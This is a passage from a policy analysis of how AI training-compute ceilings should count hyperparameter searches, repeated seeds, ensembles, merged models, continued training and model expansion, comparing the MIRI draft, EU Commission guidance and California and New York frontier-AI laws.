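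If the rule counts compute for the whole sweep, a ceiling that allows 83 complete runs also allows sixteen searches with early stopping, which cover 1,296 settings in total. A drafter who bases the ceiling on today's full grids will therefore restrict research less than they would expect from the number of complete runs. If the rule counts only the largest run, early stopping doesn't change the compute counted, because the best run still trains to the end.

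Early stopping can also discard the wrong candidates. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that successive halving depends on early rankings matching later ones. The first round may eliminate a setting that learns slowly but would finish best. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) reduce this risk by running several such searches, some with many short runs and others with fewer, longer ones. In the example above, their method would take about 25 full runs, or 3 × 10^21 FLOP. They found it 5 to 30 times faster than popular methods that use earlier results to choose the next setting but do not stop weak runs early.

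Newer methods save compute by choosing more informative runs. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) addresses the same kind of problem as the Step Law. Its method chooses each run because it is expected to reduce the fitted law's uncertainty the most per unit of compute, and it tends to favour small models. It needed less than a tenth of the compute of a conventional grid search. A tenth of the Step Law sweep's compute would be about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is still three times the ceiling.

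### Settings transferred from small models

Researchers can save even more compute by tuning a small model and transferring the settings to a large one. The Step Law does this with formulas fitted to data. An older approach, μP, changes how a model is set up so that a learning rate found on a narrow model also works on a wider one. Li, Zheng and colleagues note that μP gives no guidance on choosing a batch size or adjusting the learning rate for a different amount of data.

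A laboratory that plans the run of 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP from the previous section and wants to compare nine settings at full size would need 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) instead crosses three learning rates with three batch sizes on each of four small models, two with 100 million active parameters and two with 500 million. If each of these 36 runs used 20 tokens per parameter, the whole grid would take about 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the compute needed to tune at full size.

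The large run and the small grid together total 1.02 × 10^22, slightly over the ceiling. Under the comparison test they count as one experiment, because the laboratory used the small runs to choose settings for the large one. If the rule counts only the largest run, the laboratory stays below the ceiling.

The laboratory might also publish the small grid as a separate study and then cite it as existing knowledge. Casper and colleagues would generally exempt openly available resources, since nobody can trace the compute behind all of them. But they suggest regulators may still want to count resources the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began. They are thinking of resources such as partly trained models, though a drafter could apply the same exception to published settings.

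Even an honest laboratory may not know exactly how much compute its tuning used. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), which uses μP to transfer hyperparameters, estimates that its language-model experiments took roughly 39,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours. The upper figure is 28 percent higher than the lower one. The estimate is based on typical run times and includes an allowance for debugging and repeated runs.

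### Runs that copy each other's weights

In population-based training, the runs do share weights. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) describes a group of models that train at the same time with different settings. Periodically, a poorly performing model copies the weights and settings of a better one, changes the settings slightly, and continues training. The final model may have trained with a series of settings that nobody chose in advance.

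A cluster's job records can make population based training look like a very large number of tiny experiments. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built at Google and DeepMind that divides the work into short "trials". Each trial loads existing weights, trains for a small number of steps and reports to a controller. The team used the system to train a model that generates human speech.

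If the laboratory trained its hundred models this way, splitting each model's training into fifty trials, its records would show 5,000 trials of 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP each. A rule that counted only the largest trial would cover 0.02 percent of the compute.

Tracing the winner's ancestry doesn't solve the problem either. Its weights came through one line of fifty trials, which used only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP in total. The European Commission counts the compute behind weights that a developer uses to initialise a model, so it would include that line. But the other 4,950 trials also shaped the final model, by determining which weights survived and which settings they trained with. The exclusion for lessons learnt by humans shouldn't apply to these trials, since an algorithm did the comparing and copying.

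The simplest rule is to treat the whole population as one training run once any member copies another's weights. Scher and colleagues may have meant this when they listed "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" as training runs. In an ordinary sweep, the runs update parameters and the search only compares them, whereas in population-based training the search itself overwrites parameters. They don't specify in the draft whether they meant the phrase this narrowly.

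### How much seeds matter

A new seed typically gives a model different starting parameters and a different order of training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this affects language models. The study added nine runs with new seeds to the existing run at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each of the fifty models trained on about 300 billion tokens with the same code and hyperparameters.

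By the usual formula, the largest runs took about 7.4 × 10^20 FLOP each, and all fifty together took about 1.2 × 10^22. One seed at each size would have taken a tenth of that total, so the study passed 10^22 FLOP only because of the repeated seeds.

Most seeds made little difference to average accuracy. Only two of the fifty models fell more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Both had 410 million parameters, and their training loss also spiked. The true rate of such failures is uncertain because there were only ten runs at that size. But a team that picked one of those ten at random would have had a one in five chance of getting an outlier, and a team that picked three would have had a one in fifteen chance of getting mostly outliers.

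Stopping the bad runs early would not have saved much compute. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

### Whether to exempt repeats

Under a ceiling of 10^22, the laboratory can test 83 settings once or 27 settings three times. If every repeat counts toward the ceiling, many teams would probably cut repeats before settings and rely on single runs, and van der Wal and colleagues warn that conclusions from single runs can mislead.

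That argument for exempting exact repeats is weaker for a research ceiling than it first appears. A repeat tests no new idea, but researchers use it to learn whether an improvement is real, which is part of the knowledge the ceiling is meant to limit. Reliable results also needn't take many repeats. The laboratory could test 73 settings once and then train the best five with two more seeds each, for the same total of 83 runs.

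The exemption matters more when a single run is close to the ceiling. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group's set of ten models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 210 billion tokens with a different seed. Training one takes about 8.8 × 10^21 FLOP, so one repeat would bring the total to 1.8 × 10^22. An unlimited exemption would count only the first model and exclude the 7.9 × 10^22 FLOP used to train the other nine.

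The group would also have ten large models instead of one. It could release the one that happened to score best, or combine all ten in an ensemble, as the next section explains. An ensemble can help even when the models' average scores are almost the same, because their individual answers can still differ. In PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual answers of models that differed only in their seeds. At the end of training, the models' agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

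A drafter who wants an exemption could require the laboratory to report every repeat, and count all of them toward the ceiling if the laboratory later uses any of their weights or outputs. Requiring the laboratory to delete the extra models would be stricter, but would rule out studies like PolyPythias, which released about 7,000 checkpoints for other researchers to use.

The definition of an exact repeat should address data order as well as require the same code, settings and dataset. A new seed often changes the order of the data, and in PolyPythias it also changed how the software packed documents into training sequences. A laboratory studying the effect of data order could describe its experiments as repeats, so the rule should allow different orders only when the seed picks them at random.

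A limit on the number of repeats would not be enough by itself, since two repeats of the 7-billion-parameter model use more compute than the entire ceiling. It would be safer to limit the exempt compute, for example to a fifth of the ceiling (2 × 10^21 FLOP). That would cover the ten extra runs for the laboratory's five best settings, which take 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, but a team that wanted to repeat the larger model would have to ask for approval.

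## Ensembles and merged models

A laboratory that repeats a run to measure noise can discard the extra models or combine them. Suppose it trains eight models at 4 × 10^21 FLOP each, and the runs never exchange data. Each run is well below a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP, but if the laboratory then combines the eight models and uses the result as one model, producing it took 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

The laboratory could average the models' outputs or weights, train a new model to imitate them, or join them as parts of a larger network. In each case, the drafter has to decide when the eight runs become one experiment. They could count as one from the start if the laboratory already plans to combine the models, or only once it combines them.

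### Averaging outputs

In the simplest ensemble, every member reads the same text and scores each possible next token, and the software averages the scores. Eight members therefore take eight times as much compute to run as one.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested whether an ensemble of smaller models beats one larger model when text is scarcer than compute. They limited training to 200 million tokens of web text, which the models read many times. For each model size, they tuned the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. They extrapolated from four sizes, ranging from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43 (lower is better). An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss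 than that. They estimated that an ensemble of unlimited models of this size would reach 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen to suit an ensemble.

By the usual formula, those three members took less than 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train. Kim and colleagues call their limits rough estimates, and their largest dataset had only 1.6 billion tokens. But if the result held at larger scales, a laboratory short of data could get more from several runs below the ceiling than from any single run above it.

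In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) compared an ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models with a single 340-million-parameter model at exactly the same training compute. They budgeted 40 passes over 100 million tokens for every model, or about 8 × 10^18 FLOP on each side. The ensemble's loss was 0.16 lower. But they used no weight decay, and Kim and colleagues found that large models trained on repeated data need far more of it than usual, so the single large model was probably weaker than it could have been.

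The advantage seems to depend on scarce data. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared pairs and triples of models with larger single models, mostly without such heavy repetition. Most ensembles did worse at equal training compute. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and if the fitted trends continue, ensembles will eventually overtake single models. At the sizes tested, a laboratory with plenty of text would lose some performance by replacing one large run with an ensemble.

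If the laboratory plans an ensemble, the drafter can count all the members from the start. The training settings may reveal the plan, because Kim and colleagues got their best ensembles by training each member with twice the passes through the data and half the weight decay of a model meant to work alone. The settings are weak evidence, however, because a laboratory could hide its plan by using the ordinary ones, which Kim and colleagues' estimates suggest would raise the loss by only 0.07.

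It is also hard to say when the models become an ensemble, because the eight members remain separate files and are combined whenever someone sends them the same text and averages the answers. The most practical trigger is probably the first time the laboratory tests or uses the averaged outputs.

### Distilling the ensemble into one model

To avoid running every member of an ensemble, a laboratory can train a new model, the student, on text the ensemble generates. Kim and colleagues did this with eight 300-million-parameter models whose ensemble had a loss of 3.32. Their student, also with 300 million parameters, reached 3.36, while the best ordinary model of that size reached 3.57. The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's gain and took an eighth as much compute to run.

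Much of that gain didn't require an ensemble. A student that learned from a single teacher of its own size reached 3.43, which is two thirds of the same improvement. (The next section covers distillation from one earlier model.)

This form has a natural point for counting the members, because the student needs its own training run. In this experiment, the student's training took about 6 × 10^19 FLOP and the eight teachers' training took about 10^20. A laboratory that has to estimate the student's compute in advance can at the same time report which models generated the student's training text.

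Without such a report, an inspector might miss the connection. Kim and colleagues trained better student models on text written by individual members than on text written by the averaged ensemble, so the eight models never have to run together. Each can write its share at a different site in a different month, and the laboratory only has to combine the text. A research ceiling should add the members' compute to the student's whenever the student trains on text from several of them.

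### Averaging weights

In weight merging, the laboratory replaces several models with one of the same size. In the simplest version, each parameter is the average of the corresponding parameters in the original models, so the merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of them.

Averaging weights fails for models trained separately from scratch. When Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of two such models, the merged model scored 35 percent on three multiple-choice benchmarks, close to random guessing. When they averaged the outputs instead, pairs scored between 57 and 63 percent, depending on model size.

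Merging works much better when the members start from the same checkpoint. In another experiment, the team took Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, with four passes each:

| Model | Average score on three mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B before further training | 24.3 |
| One copy | 35.8 |
| Eight copies, outputs averaged | 40.6 |
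| Eight copies, weights averaged | 41.3 |
| One run on the full 73 billion tokens | 39.2 |

The merged model beat the single long run, but the two didn't use equal compute. The eight copies processed 128 billion tokens in total, 75 percent more than the long run, which also used a larger batch size. Each copy took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

A shared starting checkpoint is therefore only weak evidence that a laboratory could merge its models, since many laboratories start from the same public models. Output ensembles are even harder to detect this way because they work best when their members share no training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate from small models that members that share the first half of their training lose about 63 percent of the disagreement that makes averaging useful.

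Training code can provide better evidence of a plan. *SMAT* (2026) prepares separately trained models for merging by periodically scaling, masking and perturbing their parameters during training. This improves the merged model and adds less than 2 percent to training time. An inspector who found such a step could reasonably ask what the laboratory intended to merge.

Merging models uses almost no compute. If each of the laboratory's eight models has 3.3 billion parameters, averaging them takes about 2.6 × 10^10 additions. An H100 at its full rated speed would finish these in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so chip records would not reveal the merge. The merge may also not count as training under the MIRI draft, because it doesn't optimize anything.

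Some weight averages combine checkpoints from a single run. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints of a language model's pre-training run, saved about 1.6 billion tokens apart. Those checkpoints share nearly all their compute. A rule that added up the total compute behind each checkpoint would count the run almost six times, so it should specify that each operation counts once.

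### Joining separately trained experts

A laboratory can also keep the members' weights intact and combine them in a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router selects the experts that process each token. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for organizations that want to train a model together but cannot share their data.

Every participant starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. The participant copies part of each layer to make a new expert and trains this copy on its own data, while the original stays frozen beside it. Each expert thus learns to work with the public model, and through it with the experts that other participants train. The merged network then combines all the experts with the piece of the router that each participant trained. The full version has eight experts, including the public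 one, and 37 billion parameters.

Training each new expert on 50 billion tokens took roughly 2 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Training all seven took about 1.5 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP, on top of the 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP for the public model. If the ceiling were 10^22 FLOP of new training, every participant would be well below it, even though the total new training in the joined model exceeds it.

Shi and colleagues ran their main comparison on a smaller version, with the public expert and three new ones for mathematics, educational text and code. They averaged scores over 24 tasks:

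| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best single expert | 42.5 |
| Weights averaged, best version | 42.2 |
| Outputs averaged | 43.4 |
| Experts joined (FlexOlmo) | 47.8 |
| Trained jointly, same compute | 46.3 |
| Trained jointly, twice the compute | 51.5 |

The merged experts slightly outperformed a jointly trained model at the same compute, but the tests used only 100 questions per subtask, and the jointly trained model was clearly better at code. The jointly trained model also saw half as much data, because each token took about twice as much compute. Some of the merged model's score came from a short round of router training after the merge. Without that training, it scored 46.7.

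A larger test started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens. A joined model with three experts scored 52.8, while a conventional model given the same amount of further training compute scored 49.8. However, the joined model took 2.5 times as much compute to run. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) reports a similar pattern at smaller sizes. At equal compute, specialised models that were split off from a shared starting model beat the next larger single model when they had 125 million, 760 million or 1.3 billion parameters, but not when they had 350 million.

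Of the four forms, joining experts looks like the best substitute for a run above the ceiling, but it also depends most on a plan. When Shi and colleagues trained the experts without the frozen public model alongside them, the joined network scored 38.8, barely above the public model alone. A drafter can therefore count these experts together from the start, and an inspector can look for the frozen model in the training code. However, a participant may not know how many others will join or who will assemble the network.

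### The Commission's rule on combined weights

The European Commission counts the compute used to produce merged weights. This covers averaged weights and joined experts, but not ensembles whose models combine only their outputs.

Below are the totals for the eight members of 4 × 10^21 FLOP, leaving aside any checkpoint they started from. For distillation, the student is the same size as the members and trains on the same amount of text, all of it private and written by them:

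| Form of combination | European count | All compute used |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs averaged | Probably 4 × 10^21 for each member | 3.2 × 10^22 |
| Distilled into a ninth model | 5.3 × 10^21 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Weights averaged | 3.2 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^22 |
| Experts joined | 3.2 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^22 |

The first row is uncertain because the guidelines don't mention ensembles. Their general rule probably doesn't require adding the members' compute together, because no member of an output ensemble contributed to another's capabilities. The Commission could respond that the whole ensemble is one model. It deliberately reads the word "model" broadly, partly because techniques such as merging make it hard to say where one model ends. A developer could argue just as plausibly that it has built one AI system containing eight models.

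The same gap exists at the scale the law was written for. Eight models trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP if the developer merged their weights, well above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If the developer averaged only their outputs, each model would probably remain below the threshold.

A research ceiling should use the right-hand column. Otherwise a laboratory could cut its count to an eighth by leaving the members in separate files.

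### Lawful runs, unlawful total

The rule is easy to apply if the laboratory declares at the outset that it will merge its eight models. The planned total compute is 3.2 × 10^22, so the laboratory needs approval before the first run. European law similarly requires developers of large models to estimate compute before the main training run. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total will exceed the threshold. Developers who expect to stay below it must keep monitoring their use.

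But the laboratory may say it had not planned to merge the models. Suppose it trains the eight models over eight months, none of which needs approval on its own, and starts merging them in the ninth. Two models total 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is still allowed. Adding a third brings the total to 1.2 × 10^22, which exceeds the ceiling even though the laboratory trained nothing that month.

Every run was lawful when the laboratory made it, before it combined the models. Declaring the runs unlawful afterwards would punish the laboratory for something it may not have foreseen, and the compute would already have been used. If the regulator ignored undeclared combinations, laboratories would avoid writing their plans down. A rule that requires approval before an experiment is also much less effective if the regulator learns the total compute only after the last run.

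Published models make this even harder. Eight groups could each release a model trained with 4 × 10^21 FLOP, and a ninth could download and merge them. None of the nine would have trained anything above the ceiling. If the rule included the general exemption for openly available resources that Casper and colleagues suggest, almost no compute would count toward the ninth group's total.

A drafter could deal with undeclared plans by requiring approval for the combination itself. The earlier runs would stay lawful, but the laboratory could not merge, jointly test or distil more than two of its eight models without permission. Refusing permission would stop the laboratory from learning whether the combination works, which matters if the ceiling is meant to slow research. It would offer much less protection against a dangerously capable model, because the laboratory would still have all eight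 model files and could merge them in moments.

For that purpose, the regulator needs to count the runs before they happen, even when the laboratory declares no plan to combine the models. The rule could presume a plan if the training code prepares models for merging, or if the laboratory asks to combine them within, say, six months of training. Honest laboratories would sometimes fall under this presumption, for example after discovering that models they trained with different random seeds work well together. They should be able to rebut the presumption with records from before the first run.

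## Continued training from checkpoints

The totals for merged models in the previous section left out the compute used to train any checkpoint the models started from. A drafter eventually has to address this compute, because so much research begins with weights that someone else trained. Pistillo and Villalobos note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that at the end of 2024 the online library Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

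### Fresh and lineage compute

Fresh compute is the operations spent in the run at hand. Lineage compute adds all the operations spent on the checkpoints from which the run descends. The two are equal when a model trains from scratch, but otherwise they can be very far apart:

| Run | Fresh compute | Lineage compute |
|---|---|---|
| New model with 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
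| Short fine-tune of a public model with 7 billion parameters | 10^18 | 4.2 × 10^22 |
| Last of ten runs of 9 × 10^21, each continuing the one before | 9 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^22 |

FlexOlmo's participants started from the public model in the second row. Training it for another 10^18 FLOP takes about 17 minutes on one H100 at full rated speed.

A ceiling of 10^22 on fresh compute permits all three runs, including the third, in which the laboratory produces a model with total compute of nine times the ceiling by stopping and restarting. A ceiling of 10^22 on lineage compute prevents that, but it also forbids the 17-minute fine-tune and any other training on that public model. Raising the lineage ceiling doesn't help much. It would have to be above 4 × 10^25 to allow small experiments on the largest open models, and then anyone could train a new model from scratch with that much compute.

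A drafter who wants to prevent dangerously capable models could limit lineage compute and give existing models a separate allowance for further training, roughly as MIRI does. Fresh compute is the better basis for limiting what researchers learn, as long as a laboratory can't exclude its own earlier runs from the count.

### Counting every ancestor

A lineage count can stop at the run that produced the checkpoint, or it can go further back. One proposal, which would cap the size of a run's compute graph, counts every computation in the run's causal history. If model Z is a fine-tune of model Y, and Y is a fine-tune of model X, the training of both X and Y counts towards the limit for Z. So does the training of any model that wrote part of the training data.

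It makes sense to trace weights recursively, from each parent checkpoint to its own parent. Otherwise, a laboratory could hide a large training run by briefly fine-tuning the resulting checkpoint and declaring only the fine-tuned version as the parent.

Recursive counting quickly becomes unworkable for data. About 4 × 10^25 FLOP went into Tülu 405B. If it generated a single document in the training set of a 10^18 FLOP experiment, the recursive count for that experiment would be about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who trains on recent web pages is probably using some text from models of that size, so most new experiments would exceed any ceiling low enough to restrict research. The proposal has a safe harbour for runs that start from random parameters and use only data that provably existed before September 2021, but researchers who relied on it could not use text from the last five years.

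A drafter could apply recursion only to the weights. For data, the experimenter would count the operations used to generate it, as an earlier section recommended. The rule could treat the training of the model that generated the data separately, as part of distillation.

### One checkpoint, fifty continuations

The total compute of several runs from the same checkpoint is easy to get wrong. Suppose the ceiling is 10^22 FLOP and a laboratory trains a checkpoint with 8 × 10^21 FLOP. It then continues training from that checkpoint fifty times, using 10^20 FLOP and a different mix of data each time.

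| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage of each final model | 8 × 10^21 + 10^20 | 8.1 × 10^21 |
| Fresh compute of all 51 runs | 8 × 10^21 + 50 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Sum of the fifty lineages | 50 × 8.1 × 10^21 | 4.05 × 10^23 |

None of the fifty models exceeds the ceiling by itself, but the experiment as a whole does, because the laboratory's chips did 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The last total is wrong because it counts the parent fifty times, but a regulator who asked for the lineage compute of every model and added up the answers would get that figure.

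To avoid the mistake, the rule should count each run once:

compute of an experiment = sum of fresh compute over all distinct runs in the experiment and its ancestry

The laboratory lists every run in the group and every run that any of them descends from, removes duplicates, and adds up the compute used by the remaining runs.

A continuation may also start from a checkpoint saved partway through the parent run. If all fifty start from the halfway point, only 4 × 10^21 of the parent's operations contributed to them, and the total falls to 9 × 10^21. A rule about models can use that figure. A research ceiling should still include the second half of the parent run if the laboratory looked at how it turned out, since other discarded runs count toward the ceiling for the same reason.

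The formula doesn't specify whether a parent counts when someone else trained it. If the laboratory downloaded the checkpoint, it performed 5 × 10^21 operations itself, and a ceiling on research could reasonably count only those. If it trained the parent itself, it should not be able to count that training as a separate, earlier experiment, because it would then have two experiments of 8 × 10^21 and 5 × 10^21 operations, both under the ceiling.

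A drafter could prevent this by counting the compute used to train a laboratory's own checkpoint once in every experiment that continues from it. This is hard on a laboratory that trains one good base model and keeps returning to it. A later study with only 25 continuations would count as 1.05 × 10^22, although its fresh compute is 2.5 × 10^21. A time limit would help, such as the six months that Casper and colleagues suggest for a developer's recently released resources, but a laboratory could then avoid the rule by waiting six months.

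### Cut-offs for modified models

Several laws and proposals set a point at which further training of an existing model starts to matter. Here is what each would mean for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^23 FLOP) and for one the size of Tülu 405B:

| Rule | Cut-off for further training | Model of 1.7 × 10^23 | Model of 4 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 | 10^23 |
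| European Commission | One third of the original compute | 5.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for models already above 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 15 percent of the original compute | 2.5 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^24 |

The MIRI limit is absolute and leads to a ban. It exists mainly because of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had released the weights. An agreement can't stop people from using those weights, but it may be able to stop them from changing the models substantially. The draft therefore treats any training of an older model as post-training, even if it closely resembles pre-training.

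As written, the limit also applies to new models. Oddly, this means a laboratory could request approval for one pre-training run of 7 × 10^23 FLOP, but could not pre-train a model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP and then post-train it with 5 × 10^23, even though the total compute is the same.

The European Commission uses its one-third rule for a different purpose, to decide when a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's legal duties. It chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so an absolute threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission expects modifiers to exceed the threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

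SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have regulated models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, for more than $10 million, would have created a new regulated model. Less fine-tuning would have produced a "derivative" of the old one. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version in which a state body would have set the fine-tuning figure from 2027. In the final version, fine-tuning a model from just below 10^26 operations to well above it apparently wouldn't have made it a regulated model.

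The 15 percent figure has the most explicit derivation. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed it for a 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations but did not mention fine-tuning. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that makes a detectable difference. They estimate that loss varies randomly by about 1 percent in the data behind the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates a language model's loss to its training compute, so they require a 2 percent improvement. They assume loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Compute must then grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, which is a 14.4 percent increase that they round up to 15.

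This calculation applies to more training of the same general kind. Fine-tuning on well-chosen data or with a new objective can improve a model much more with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a claim that UL2R, a method that continues training with a different mix of objectives, drastically improved performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute, which is too little to reach their cut-off.

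Relative cut-offs are also a poor fit for a ceiling on research. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training, so a 15 percent exemption would cover most post-training research. The exemption would also grow with the compute used to train the starting model. A laboratory working on the larger model in the table could use 6 × 10^24 FLOP, 600 times a ceiling of 10^22, without any of it counting. The Commission had good reasons to avoid penalising work on large models, but a research ceiling has to limit the absolute number of operations.

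### California and New York

SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, has no separate cut-off for modifications. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law in an online archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model.

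New York has adopted the same definition. Its governor signed an amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, points out that later training could push a model over the threshold even if its pre-training did not. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI.

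This is lineage counting for one developer's own models, and it is simpler than any of the percentages. It becomes less clear when a model passes from one company to another. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, company B adds 1.5 × 10^25 and company C adds another 10^25, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. C did not make B's modification, so it could argue that its count is only A's original run plus its own work, or 9 × 10^25.

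Even if the model counts as a frontier model, C may not be a "frontier developer". Both laws define that as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and C's own share is a tenth of that threshold. One could answer that the threshold includes the original run by definition, whoever paid for it. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them. A drafter could avoid the problem by counting all modifications, no matter who made them.

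### Staying under the cut-off again and again

A cut-off for modifications invites a developer to make several small ones. Whether they add up depends on the rule.

In the MIRI draft, the limit applies to each post-training run, and no provision adds the runs together. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would give an old model 9 × 10^23 FLOP of new training, nine times the limit. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run, so they could at least refuse the later ones. Nobody has to approve runs below the Monitored Threshold of 10^22. Twelve runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, each continuing from the last, would take a downloaded model past 10^23 FLOP of further training. By MIRI's own estimate of chip speed, sixteen H100s outside any monitored facility could finish them in about eleven weeks. (An official might reply that twelve consecutive runs are really one run with pauses, a question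 for the next section.)

The European Commission's treatment of continued training depends on who does it. The Commission treats everything the original provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as development of the same model, so all of that training counts towards the cumulative total. For anyone else, it compares the compute used for "the modification" with that used for "the original model", but does not say how to treat a series of modifications. If each comparison starts from the latest version, a modifier could make eight successive modifications of 33 percent, multiplying the compute behind the model almost tenfold, without ever becoming its provider.

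There is a gap even with one modification. Suppose a company takes someone else's model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and adds 2 × 10^24. The combined total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold for systemic risk, and the Commission counts the compute behind weights that initialise a model. But the company added only 22 percent of the original compute, so it doesn't normally become the provider, and the original provider's own version is still below the threshold. It seems neither company would have to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model and designate it.

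SB 1047 left open whether the compute from successive fine-tunes should be added together. After two fine-tunes of 2 × 10^25 operations each, the result could have counted as one new regulated model, made with 4 × 10^25 operations, or as a derivative of a derivative.

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it passes 15 percent of training compute "in one instance or in the aggregate". This works if the percentage always refers to the first training run. If each modified version became the new baseline, ten rounds of 14 percent would multiply the compute by 3.7 without any of the increase counting. California and New York have no such cut-off, so a developer's own modifications add up from the first one. A lineage ceiling could do the same. If a drafter wants to exempt small modifications, the exemption should cover a fixed total for each original model.

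### Expanding a trained model

Continued training can include making the model larger. In model expansion, a developer copies the trained parameters of a small model into part of a larger one. The rest of the parameters are new, and some of them are derived from the existing ones. The larger model then learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it has already been trained.

Suppose a laboratory trains a small model with 6 × 10^21 FLOP, expands it and trains the larger model with another 6 × 10^21. Each stage is below a ceiling of 10^22, but the total is 1.2 × 10^22, which exceeds the ceiling if compute is counted across the lineage. Counting this way doesn't prevent a laboratory from benefiting from a real gain in efficiency. If expansion saves half the compute, the laboratory could spend 9 × 10^21 FLOP in total, still under the ceiling, and get a model that would otherwise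 have taken 1.8 × 10^22.

Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20 to 76 percent. Their evidence comes from experiments published between 2022 and 2024, including these:

| Method | Model | Reported saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Staged training (2022) | Language models | Up to 22% |
| LiGO (2023) | BERT-Base | 44.7% |
| LiGO (2023) | GPT2-Medium | 22.5% |
| Mango (2023) | BERT-Base | 39.2% |
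| Mango (2023) | GPT-Base | 59.9% |
| Mango (2023) | DeiT-B | 76.4% |
| Multi-level training (2024) | Transformer models | Up to 51.6% |

These models are tiny by current standards, and the highest figure comes from DeiT-B, which classifies images. Some of the savings also depend on already having the small model. LiGO reused models half as big as the final one. Training such a model on as much text as the large one needs from scratch would take half the compute of training the large one. That is more than LiGO saved, so the gain would disappear on a lineage count. In another experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos chart, however, training the small model took only 1 percent of the total compute, and the expanded model needed about half as much as an ordinary one, so there was a saving on either count.

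FlexOlmo, which also adds parameters to a trained model, provides newer evidence at a larger scale. In the test that started from a model of 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, the version with added experts beat a conventional model given the same further training compute, although it took more compute to run. This suggests that adding parameters still improves performance at that scale, but it doesn't provide a percentage that a rule could use.

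To allow for the savings, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold to a half or, more cautiously, a fifth when a developer uses expansion. Under a ceiling of 10^22, that would mean 5 × 10^21 or 2 × 10^21. They acknowledge that the experiments were not designed to measure such savings. Better optimisers and cleaner data also save compute, and there is no obvious reason to adjust for one technique and ignore the others. Regulators would end up keeping a list of techniques and the adjustment for each. It would be simpler to count the operations in the whole lineage and lower the ceiling for everyone as methods improve.

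### Learning from a teacher

A distilled student need not inherit any of its teacher's weights, so a count that follows only checkpoints misses the teacher completely.

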